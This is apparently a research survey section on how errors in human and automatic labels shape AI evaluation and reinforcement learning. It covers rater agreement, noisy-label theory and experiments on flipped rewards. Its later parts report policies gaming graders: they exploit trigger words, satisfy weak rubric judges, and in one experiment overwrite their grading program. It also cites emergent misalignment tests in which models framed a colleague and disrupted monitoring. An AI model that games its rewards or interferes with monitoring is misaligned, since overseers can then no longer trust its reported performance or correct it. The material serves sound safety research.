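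Experts can agree almost perfectly when someone has already decided what a good answer must contain. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems for robots handle physical risks, two experts checked 400 replies for required elements, such as the source of the risk and an appropriate next action. Their kappas on the individual elements were between 0.97 and 1. With a similar checklist, the three psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a mental-health reply reminds the user that it comes from an AI, but they would still disagree about whether the reminder is necessary.

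The choice of question can matter even when two people almost always give the same answer. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when AI agents should ask before acting, and two reviewers checked 200 of the agents' tool calls. They agreed on safety 98.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79. On correctness they agreed 95.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.17. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

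kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

One reviewer marked 197 calls correct and the other 192, so they would agree about 94.6% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 95.5% of the time, which makes kappa (0.955 − 0.946) / (1 − 0.946), or about 0.17. The reviewers disagreed about whether a safer substitute for the expected action counts as correct.

### Noise and bias in human labels

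Defenders of automatic labels often reply to critics that human labels are noisy, costly and biased too, and this evidence supports them. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Wan and colleagues' annotator could tell whether code would work, but could not always tell whether a historical claim about an unfamiliar country was false. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, training on a model's harmlessness labels gave better results than training on people's.

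Averaging more raters reduces noise, at a price. If one rater has a given ICC, the average of k similar raters has

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Across all factors, a single psychiatrist's ICC was 0.269, which gives 0.525 for the average of three. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, would require averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists, or 32 for the factor on boundaries. Those averages would reliably estimate what psychiatrists think on average, but that view could still be wrong, and averaging would hide their disagreement.

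Sometimes the disagreement depends on who the raters are. DICES, a collection of safety ratings for conversations with AI, records information about its raters and their ratings. Jafari and colleagues report that the raters disagreed substantially and that demographic factors systematically predicted how they disagreed.

A majority vote discards disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose 20 of 100 raters belong to a group that a phrase insults. All 20 mark it harmful, and the other 80 mark it harmless. The majority label is "harmless", and a judge that always calls the phrase harmless gets a perfect score on it. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change the label.

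Model judges could lose minority views in this way, but the comparisons described above don't show whether they do, because none scores a judge against separate groups of raters. A fair test would compare how well a judge predicts each group's ratings. People can also lose minority views when they combine many ratings into one label.

### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They chose this task because evaluating safety research often depends on human judgment. Many safety questions have no clear measure of progress, unlike much of mathematics and software engineering.

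The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing.

The 77% figure comes from a study in which ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, with four researchers reading each one. Before discussion, their preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer, and other researchers' scores agreed with it 77% of the time.

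TASTE therefore measures agreement with confident experts on the clearest cases. It doesn't show which proposals would have led to better research. On the many pairs that the filter removed, people had no stable preference for a model to reproduce.

The recorded discussions help to separate human error from other causes of disagreement. A language model sorted the reasons:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
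|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the original question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Careful reading and better background knowledge could remove some of these disagreements, and experiments could settle those about expectations, but the 21% that come from different priorities would remain.

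Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models' judgments also depended too much on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions to avoid this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points.

Readers of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance to think. People spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The models also had no discussion stage. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest, which gives the objection some support.

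Being newer did not help in this test. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 both came out after Fable 5, and neither did clearly better than guessing. But the test has only 92 pairs, too few to rank models whose scores are close.

### What people add

People might add information to a model judge's verdict by choosing among values, supplying context missing from the record, knowing who is harmed, and recognizing hazards that no rule covers.

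The evidence is strongest for values. The psychiatrists disagreed about what a good reply should do, Wan and colleagues' annotator had to decide whether useless weapon instructions count as harmful, and the safety researchers weighed novelty against importance differently. People can make choices like these without labeling every case. A clinic can decide that each reply must remind users they are talking to an AI, and a model can then check for the reminder. Waymo made a similar choice in its rating rules for driving paths when it set the penalty for unnecessary braking relative to the penalty for a safety problem. If nobody makes such a choice openly, whoever trains the judge or writes its prompt makes it implicitly.

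The case that missing context calls for human judgment rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. A psychiatrist in a clinic can draw on a patient's history, posture and tone of voice, but the three psychiatrists in the study had only the text, just as a model judge would. One of them complained of not knowing how isolated a user was or what the user would do next. A human labeler adds context only if they have access to it, as a therapist does when seeing the patient again a week later. Some missing context can be supplied automatically. OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because it scored each reply without the request, which a developer could include without human labeling.

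DICES shows that raters' backgrounds help predict their judgments, so a team that hires similar people will probably miss some of the disagreement. This doesn't establish that members of an affected group always judge harm more accurately. A model might still be able to learn to predict their ratings, but someone has to collect those ratings before anyone can check the model's predictions.

None of the studies above shows that people are better than models at recognizing new hazards, because none gave people and models the same unsorted examples and counted what each found. People did notice some unanticipated hazards. Apple's researchers discovered simulator bugs by watching videos of supposed driving incidents, and Wan and colleagues' annotator marked harmful misinformation that one evaluator had no category for. But these people looked at cases that someone had already selected, and other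 evaluators did cover misinformation.

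## How random label errors affect what a model learns

Checkers, model judges and people all mislabel some examples, but a system trained on their labels doesn't necessarily learn their mistakes. If the errors are random, meaning equally likely on every example with the same true label, they tend to cancel out over many examples. Errors can be random even when they are common, as when a labeler flips 30% of its labels by chance. But if a labeler is wrong about only 1% of messages and those messages all use the same slang, its errors aren't random.

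### Supervised learning from flipped labels

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) proves that a classifier can learn from randomly flipped labels if the developer knows both error rates and they add up to less than 1 (that is, J is above zero). The two rates can differ, so the result covers a labeler that approves 30% of unsafe messages and rejects 20% of safe ones.

Their method changes the loss, the number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label and that training tries to reduce. Let L(safe) and L(unsafe) be the ordinary losses of one prediction under each label, and let FA and FR be the false-accept and false-reject rates. The corrected losses are

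for a message labeled safe: [(1 − FA) × L(safe) − FR × L(unsafe)] / J

for a message labeled unsafe: [(1 − FR) × L(unsafe) − FA × L(safe)] / J

With FA at 0.3 and FR at 0.2, J is 0.5. The corrected loss is 1.4 × L(safe) − 0.4 × L(unsafe) for a message labeled safe, and 1.6 × L(unsafe) − 0.6 × L(safe) for one labeled unsafe. A truly safe message gets the first loss 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so its average loss is exactly L(safe). The same calculation gives L(unsafe) for a truly unsafe message. On average, the classifier therefore trains as if every label were correct.

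The correction makes individual losses vary more, so the classifier needs more data. The theorem bounds how much worse the learned classifier can be than the best one of its type, and the main term in this bound is proportional to 1/J. For linear classifiers, the term is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so if J is halved, keeping the term the same size takes about four times as many examples.

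Without a correction, the classifier's cutoff shifts unless safe and unsafe messages are mislabeled at the same rate. In the example, a message with a 40% chance of being safe gets the label "safe" half the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5). With enough data, a classifier trained on these labels approves every message that is more than 40% likely to be safe, when the cutoff should be 50%. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the classifier's two kinds of mistakes differently also fixes this.

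### Why the sign of J matters in reinforcement learning

Rad and colleagues analyzed how random errors affect reinforcement learning with GRPO. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer to some prompt. A good answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FR, and a bad one earns it with probability FA. The difference between these probabilities is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so

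average score of good answers − average score of bad answers = J / σ

Since σ is positive, training makes good answers more likely when J is positive, makes bad answers more likely when J is negative, and has no consistent effect when J is zero.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the labeler has the same error rates as before, 30% false accepts and 20% false rejects. The average reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and σ is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.50. The gap between good and bad answers, J/σ, is 0.5 / 0.50, or about 1.0. With perfect labels, J is 1, σ is 0.5 and the gap is 2.0, so learning from the noisy labels starts at about half the speed.

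In this analysis, any labeler with a positive J eventually leads the policy to the same result as a perfect one, and errors only delay it. The delay can grow late in training, because the probability of a bad answer eventually falls in proportion to 1/t if the labeler makes false rejects and 1/t² if it doesn't, where t is training time. Making the remaining bad answers ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long with false rejects and about three times as long without them.

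The result depends on several assumptions:

- The policy must sometimes produce good answers, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.
- Each error must be independent of everything about the answer except whether it is good or bad.
- The analysis treats updates as very small and groups of answers as very large.
- Training must continue for long enough, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

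Many developers use such a penalty, called a KL penalty, to keep training stable. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that it gives more bad answers when J is lower, however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed training budget in which random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

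### Flipping the results of unit tests

Rad and colleagues tested their analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 Python tasks. They treated the unit-test results as correct and randomly flipped some of them. They trained the model five times at each setting, without a KL penalty, and measured how many of 594 new problems it solved on the first attempt.

| J | False accepts | False rejects | Problems solved |
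|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| No training | – | – | 12.8% |

Learning reversed direction where the theory predicts. Raising false accepts from 50% to 60% turned a useless reward into one that destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the models trained on noisy labels were still behind those trained on perfect labels, so the experiment doesn't confirm that both lead to the same final result.

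At a J of 0.3, false accepts did more damage than false rejects. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result on late training, but that result favors the checker with no false rejects, which did worse here. Their formula for the score gap between right and wrong answers explains it better. For the untrained model, which got about 87% of its answers wrong, the gap is about 1.6 with only false rejects and 0.7 with only false accepts, compared with 3.0 for perfect labels. When a checker accepts only a few answers, all of them right, each one gets a high score. The right answers hardly stand out when the checker also accepts 70% of the wrong ones.

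The order reverses once most answers are good. With 90% good answers, the same formula gives a gap of about 0.7 if the only errors are false rejects and 1.8 if they are false accepts. A safety policy that already behaves well most of the time might therefore learn more slowly from a labeler that often rejects safe replies than from one that often accepts unsafe ones. This applies only to learning speed and doesn't make false accepts less dangerous.

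### A model that tolerated 40% flips and one that didn't

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned a reward and right answers earned none. They used PPO, a method that compares each reward with another network's prediction instead of with a group average.

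With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from about 5% on MATH-500 before training to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero with only 30% of rewards reversed. J was 0.4, for which the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. The sign of J evidently isn't enough to predict what happens to a particular model.

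Lv and colleagues suggested that Qwen tolerates label errors because wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. They tested this with a reward that counted phrases such as "first, I need to" and ignored correctness. The model still reached 70.21%. Its performance then declined because its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space for an answer.

This test also makes the tolerance for flipped rewards less impressive. Correct rewards beat the phrase reward by only 5.6 points, and rewards with 40% flipped beat it by 1.8. Most of the improvement from 5% didn't depend on knowing which answers were right, so we could learn little from this experiment about the value of accurate labels.

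Qwen models may also have seen some of the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Completely random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, almost as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards, but the gain largely disappeared on a newer test.

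Researchers also disagree about whether flipping the labels of individual answers is harmful. Lv and colleagues argue that it only slows learning, so they reversed the labels of all the answers to a question instead. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping 10% of individual labels lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing every label in up to 15% of answer groups lowered it by less than 2. The way GRPO calculates scores may explain the difference. If all eight answers to a question are right, reversing all eight rewards leaves them equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. Flipping just one gives that correct answer a score of about −2.65.

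### Wrong answers in the answer key

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenged the idea that label quality hardly matters. In an earlier experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on supposedly 100% wrong answers came within 5% of a model trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. They then checked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic math checker and a model judge, and manually reviewed samples. They removed 16.4% of the answers because they were correct. Some of these had been labeled wrong because the problem had several valid answers, and others because they matched the key but had a different format.

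The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. Trained on wrong answers, it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

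Zhu and Kang found a similar loss with natural errors in BIRD, a collection of questions that a model has to turn into database queries, with reference queries written by people. They checked 600 of its training examples and corrected 372. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The checker compared query results accurately, but many of its labels were wrong because people had made mistakes in the reference queries.

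An error in an answer key affects the same question in the same way every time, unlike a random flip. Its effect depends on whether the policy ever gives the wrong answer in the key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such an answer "active" if the policy can produce it and "inactive" if it can't.

The table shows the average GRPO scores for a question that receives two right answers, four answers with the same mistake and two with other mistakes. The random flips have the error rates used earlier, 30% false accepts and 20% false rejects.

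| Labels | Score of right answers | Score of the common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Random flips | +0.80 | −0.27 |
| Key contains an answer nobody gave | 0 | 0 |
| Key contains the common mistake | −1.00 | +1.00 |

Random label flips weaken the reward, but it still favors correct answers. If a question's labeled answer is wrong and the model never produces it, the model learns nothing from that question. If the model sometimes does produce it, the reward favors the wrong answer over the correct one. J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is then negative for that question even if it is positive for the dataset as a whole. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the same error recurs.

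Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of wrong answer by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The model averaged 24.8 on six mathematics tests before training.

| Share of wrong answers in the key | Score with inactive wrong answers | Score with active wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

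With 90% inactive wrong answers, the model could learn from only 80 problems, but its score still rose by more than 11 points. With 90% active wrong answers, it performed worse than before training. At 30% to 70%, the effects of the two kinds differed little, so active wrong answers did not always cause a collapse.

One reason is that learning carries over between questions. Yang and colleagues found that when half the answers in the key were wrong, the model's accuracy at first rose about equally on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems. The correct labels taught it methods that also worked on the mislabeled problems. Later, as the wrong rewards took effect, it improved more slowly on the mislabeled ones.

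Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two studies don't conflict, because Lv and colleagues used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already tended to give. The length of training may also matter. Lv and colleagues' published results cover 150 steps of at most 128 questions each, which is less than one pass through their 57,000 questions. Zhu and Kang's model went through its wrong answers three times.

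The effect of label errors depends on the model and the error rate as well as the kind of error. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's own most common wrong answer, which is an active error. Most of their models performed nearly as well when up to 30% of the answers were wrong as when all were correct. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models got worse starting at 50%.

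The choice of questions may explain part of this difference. Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so there were always right answers to reinforce. The model's earlier training also mattered. In mathematics, Llama earned almost as much reward from wrong answer keys as from correct ones, apparently because it learned individual answers rather than better reasoning. Additional training on mathematical text and worked solutions before reinforcement learning let a Llama model improve even when 70% of the key was wrong.

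### What must hold for safety labels

These experiments measured performance on mathematics, science, graph problems, code and database queries, not safety. They also relied heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

The evidence closest to safety training comes from open-ended requests for help. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with three reward models that identified helpful replies with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. Half of the test replies were helpful, so these accuracies correspond to J values of about 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' replies to 200 requests. The model trained with the 85% reward model won only 4 percentage points more comparisons than it lost against the model trained with the 75% one, but 25 points more against the model trained with the 65% one. In mathematics,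 Qwen-2.5-7B had done well with a J of 0.2. The 65% reward model also gave most replies similar scores, so its errors may not explain the whole difference.

The theory applies to safety labels only if the errors are random. Some may be, such as a judge's inconsistent verdicts on borderline replies. But the judges described earlier made more mistakes on certain subjects and on certain models' writing, and a policy may learn to use wording that triggers errors. J also has to be positive for each kind of harm. Suppose a judge has a J of 0.8 on 95% of prompts and −0.2 on the other 5%, all about one drug. Its average J is 0.75, but training would still make the policy's answers about that drug worse.

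Correct labels would also have to improve the model's responses to mislabeled cases, as they did in mathematics. This is plausible for closely related requests, since a model that learns not to explain one weapon may also stop explaining another. It is less clear that correct labels about weapons would improve replies to people in crisis, where refusing can itself be harmful.

The policy has to produce both safe and unsafe replies often enough for the labeler to compare them. If it gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight will contain one. A labeler that randomly rejects 20% of safe replies will reject at least one in 83% of groups where all eight are safe, and GRPO will then make some safe replies less likely for no reason. These mistakes cancel out on average, but roughly 100 groups would contain them for every group with a harmful reply. Developers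 can improve this ratio by training on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, as Bai and colleagues did for Constitutional AI.

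## How systematic label errors are learned as behavior

A systematic error, unlike a random one, depends on a feature of the prompt or the response, such as a topic, a format or a single word. If the feature is in the response and training rewards it, the policy can learn to produce it more often.

A simplified example shows how this changes the error rate. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly. Another 2% of its answers are wrong but contain a phrase that makes the checker accept them, and the checker rejects the other 68%. Training then replaces the rejected answers with accepted ones, keeping the same 15-to-1 ratio of correct to wrong answers among them.

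| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30% | 75% | 94% |
| Wrong answers with the phrase | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Other wrong answers | 68% | 20% | 0% |
| False-accept rate | 3% | 20% | 100% |

The false-accept rate rises from 3% to 100%, although training never favors the phrase over a right answer. The checker rejects ordinary mistakes, so training eliminates them and leaves only the mistakes the checker accepts. If the checker's errors had been random, the rate would have stayed at 3%.

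This example ends with only 6% of answers wrong, but the damage can be much greater when the phrase is easier to learn than the task. The phrase can be easier because it earns a reward on every question, while the model has to work out each right answer separately.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues studied this process by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a close variant of GRPO and new problems at every step. A program can compute each sum exactly, so they could track true accuracy separately from the reward. The table shows the trained models' first-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems.

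| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
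| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors did limited damage, as the theory predicts, but rewarding the word "python" left both models far worse than before training. They learned to write what looked like a Python program, which they could not run, and then give an arbitrary number as its result. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.054, while the right answer is 79.637.

In the "Certainly" case, the models started their answers with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Their accuracy stopped improving because nearly every answer earned the reward, which left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. Accuracy stalled for the same reason when the checker accepted near misses, as the false-accept rate approached 100% by about step 50.

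Systematic false rejects also changed behavior, but they harmed accuracy much less. In one test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost no right answers earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. A policy can often find another way to express a right answer, and the reward still favors right answers.

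### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues explain the different outcomes by two properties of the trigger, the feature that makes the checker accept an answer. One is its initial frequency, the share of the untrained model's answers that contain it. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than the model's other answers to the same question:

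C = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain the trigger

Here A*(y) is the GRPO score that answer y would get from a perfect checker. For example, in a group with two right and two wrong answers, each right answer scores +1 and each wrong answer scores −1. If a phrase appears in one right answer and two wrong ones across several such groups, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1) / 3, or about −0.33.

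They tested this explanation with about 60 three-word phrases, training OLMo once for each phrase with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
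| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

When labels mistakenly reward a phrase that usually accompanies right answers, the model uses the phrase more as it gives more right answers, and accuracy then levels off. If the phrase usually accompanies wrong answers but is rare, the error does no harm because the model learns to answer correctly without it. If such a phrase is common, training reinforces it before the model learns better habits. One model rewarded for the phrase "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem.

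The checker's error rate at the start would not have predicted these results. The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, but one left the model with 68% accuracy and the other with 2%. In another test, the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This let through fewer wrong answers than accepting near misses on both sides, but it led to lower accuracy, probably because it pushed the model's estimates in one direction.

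The outcome also depends on the model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the same flaw in the checker had no effect on it.

How consistently the checker makes the error also matters. When it accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but partly recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. The models likely did not learn to use the trigger because it earned the reward only half the time, while a right answer always earned it.

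The pattern held across three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But these results come from single, deliberately planted errors in one arithmetic task, and real checkers can have several flaws that interact. Conditional advantage is also hard to measure because it requires correct labels, which developers using automatic labels usually lack.

### Code tests that rewarded wrong programs

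Natural errors don't always spread this way. Zhang, who audited the wrongly rewarded Python programs discussed earlier, also measured how those rewards affected the model. He trained two groups of models on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. One group earned rewards for passing the small original test suites, and the other for passing the much larger set of additional tests.

The original, weak tests produced 8.37 points more training reward, but on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The weak tests raised the models' training scores without making the models measurably worse.

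The share of rewarded programs that were wrongly accepted also hardly changed, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in two other model families either. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs for most of the recurring errors. Zhang concludes that the tests selected mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them new ones.

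The wrong programs probably had too little in common for the policy to exploit them. In the arithmetic experiments, one word earned a reward on every problem, but here a wrong program that passed the tests for one task usually didn't help with the next. On the task with the most persistent error, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, so the model had not settled on a single way to pass the tests.

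Checking the tests before training helped locate the errors in this case. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Tasks with higher counts tended to have more wrong rewards later, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The count could not show whether these errors would do any harm.

These results come from short training runs on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model might find more general weaknesses in the tests, as one did in Rajan's audit. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments in which the policy could overwrite its grading program. One model eventually overwrote it in 99.9% of its attempts, and its real success rate was 1.2%.

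### Judges that the policy learns to satisfy

Model judges make the same errors across many prompts, so a policy has more to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the rubric items the judge had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

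| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress in medicine under the weak judge was false. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar increase. A separate medical benchmark supports the stronger models' verdicts, though these aren't ground truth. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

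In 36% of errors, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it credited something the answer had not actually stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These proportions stayed nearly constant during training and were similar for both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The policy produced more answers that exploited these same weaknesses, not new kinds.

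The training reward kept rising after real quality had peaked, so it could not be used to detect the peak. A better signal came from having the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measuring how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in quality as judged by the stronger models.

These rubrics rewarded completeness even at the expense of accuracy. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding something. With the stronger judge, the policy satisfied more of the items about what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those about what to avoid (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each step on a random subset of the rubric, so that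 the policy can't rely on a fixed template. This makes existing criteria harder to exploit but can't supply ones missing from the rubric.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge to study how a policy finds them. They added 0.5 to the ordinary score whenever a reply contained certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular format. They tested each bias on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, for eight training runs in all.

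The policy began exploiting the bias in six of the runs, after between 68 and 478 steps. The timing depended on how often the favored feature appeared in successful replies before any exploitation began. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful replies / odds of the feature in failed replies

A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful replies. Exploitation began at steps 68 and 116 when the ratio was 1.02 and 1.09, but at steps 478 and 460 when it was 0.53 and 0.57. This agrees with the arithmetic results, since a feature that accompanies good answers spreads while the policy is still learning the task. Six runs are too few to establish an exact relation. The policy never exploited the other two biases, but it might have with more training.

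A bias that the model learned to exploit only late in training could still do harm. The medical model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, below both its score of 42.8 before training and the 47.4 of a model trained without a planted bias. A developer who stopped monitoring after 300 steps could have missed a bias that the model learned to exploit later.

Biases that nobody planted can be just as damaging. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned that the judge would accept an empty answer. In another experiment, 94% of a model's outputs became the same short opening phrase with no solution after it. In a third study, judges that reasoned before scoring were harder to exploit, but the policy learned to write replies that also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation.

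### A reversed label that the average hides

Errors tied to the prompt behave differently because the policy can't affect what users ask, but it can still learn whatever the judge rewards on those prompts. The previous section described an imaginary judge with a J of 0.8 on 95% of prompts and −0.2 on the other 5%, all about one drug. The table extends that example with invented numbers. It assumes that training continues to its limit and that nothing the policy learns from other prompts affects its answers about the drug.

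| | Other prompts (95%) | Prompts about the drug (5%) | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies the judge approves | 90% | 70% | 89% |
| Harmful replies the judge approves | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| J | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.75 |
| Harmful replies before training | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful replies after training | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Judge's approval before training | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Judge's approval after training | 90% | 90% | 90% |

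Training removes every harmful reply on the other prompts and every safe reply about the drug. The judge's approval rate rises from 74% to 90% in both groups of prompts, so even a developer who checked the drug prompts separately would see only improvement. The overall share of harmful replies falls from 20% to 5%, which also looks like success. But all the remaining harmful replies are about the drug, so the false-accept rate rises from 14% to 90%. Measuring this rate requires labels from a source other than the judge.

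### From exploited graders to other misbehavior

In these experiments, the policy learned to do the task badly. A policy rewarded for cheating may also learn to misbehave more generally. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported that models that had learned to exploit the graders of coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nothing in the training tasks rewarded the other misbehavior.

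In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, since outsiders have no access to Anthropic's models or training tasks. They used programming problems whose graders had three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 artificial news articles, blog posts and research papers that described the loopholes.

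Most models in the first version learned to cheat despite the instruction. In the second, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers then gave the models six tests of misaligned behavior. The table shows results from two runs of each Olmo model trained on the articles. It lists the two tests with the highest rates of misbehavior and the average of all six.

| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average of six tests |
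|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The averages depend heavily on one test. In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker, because its comparison model had become somewhat misaligned too.

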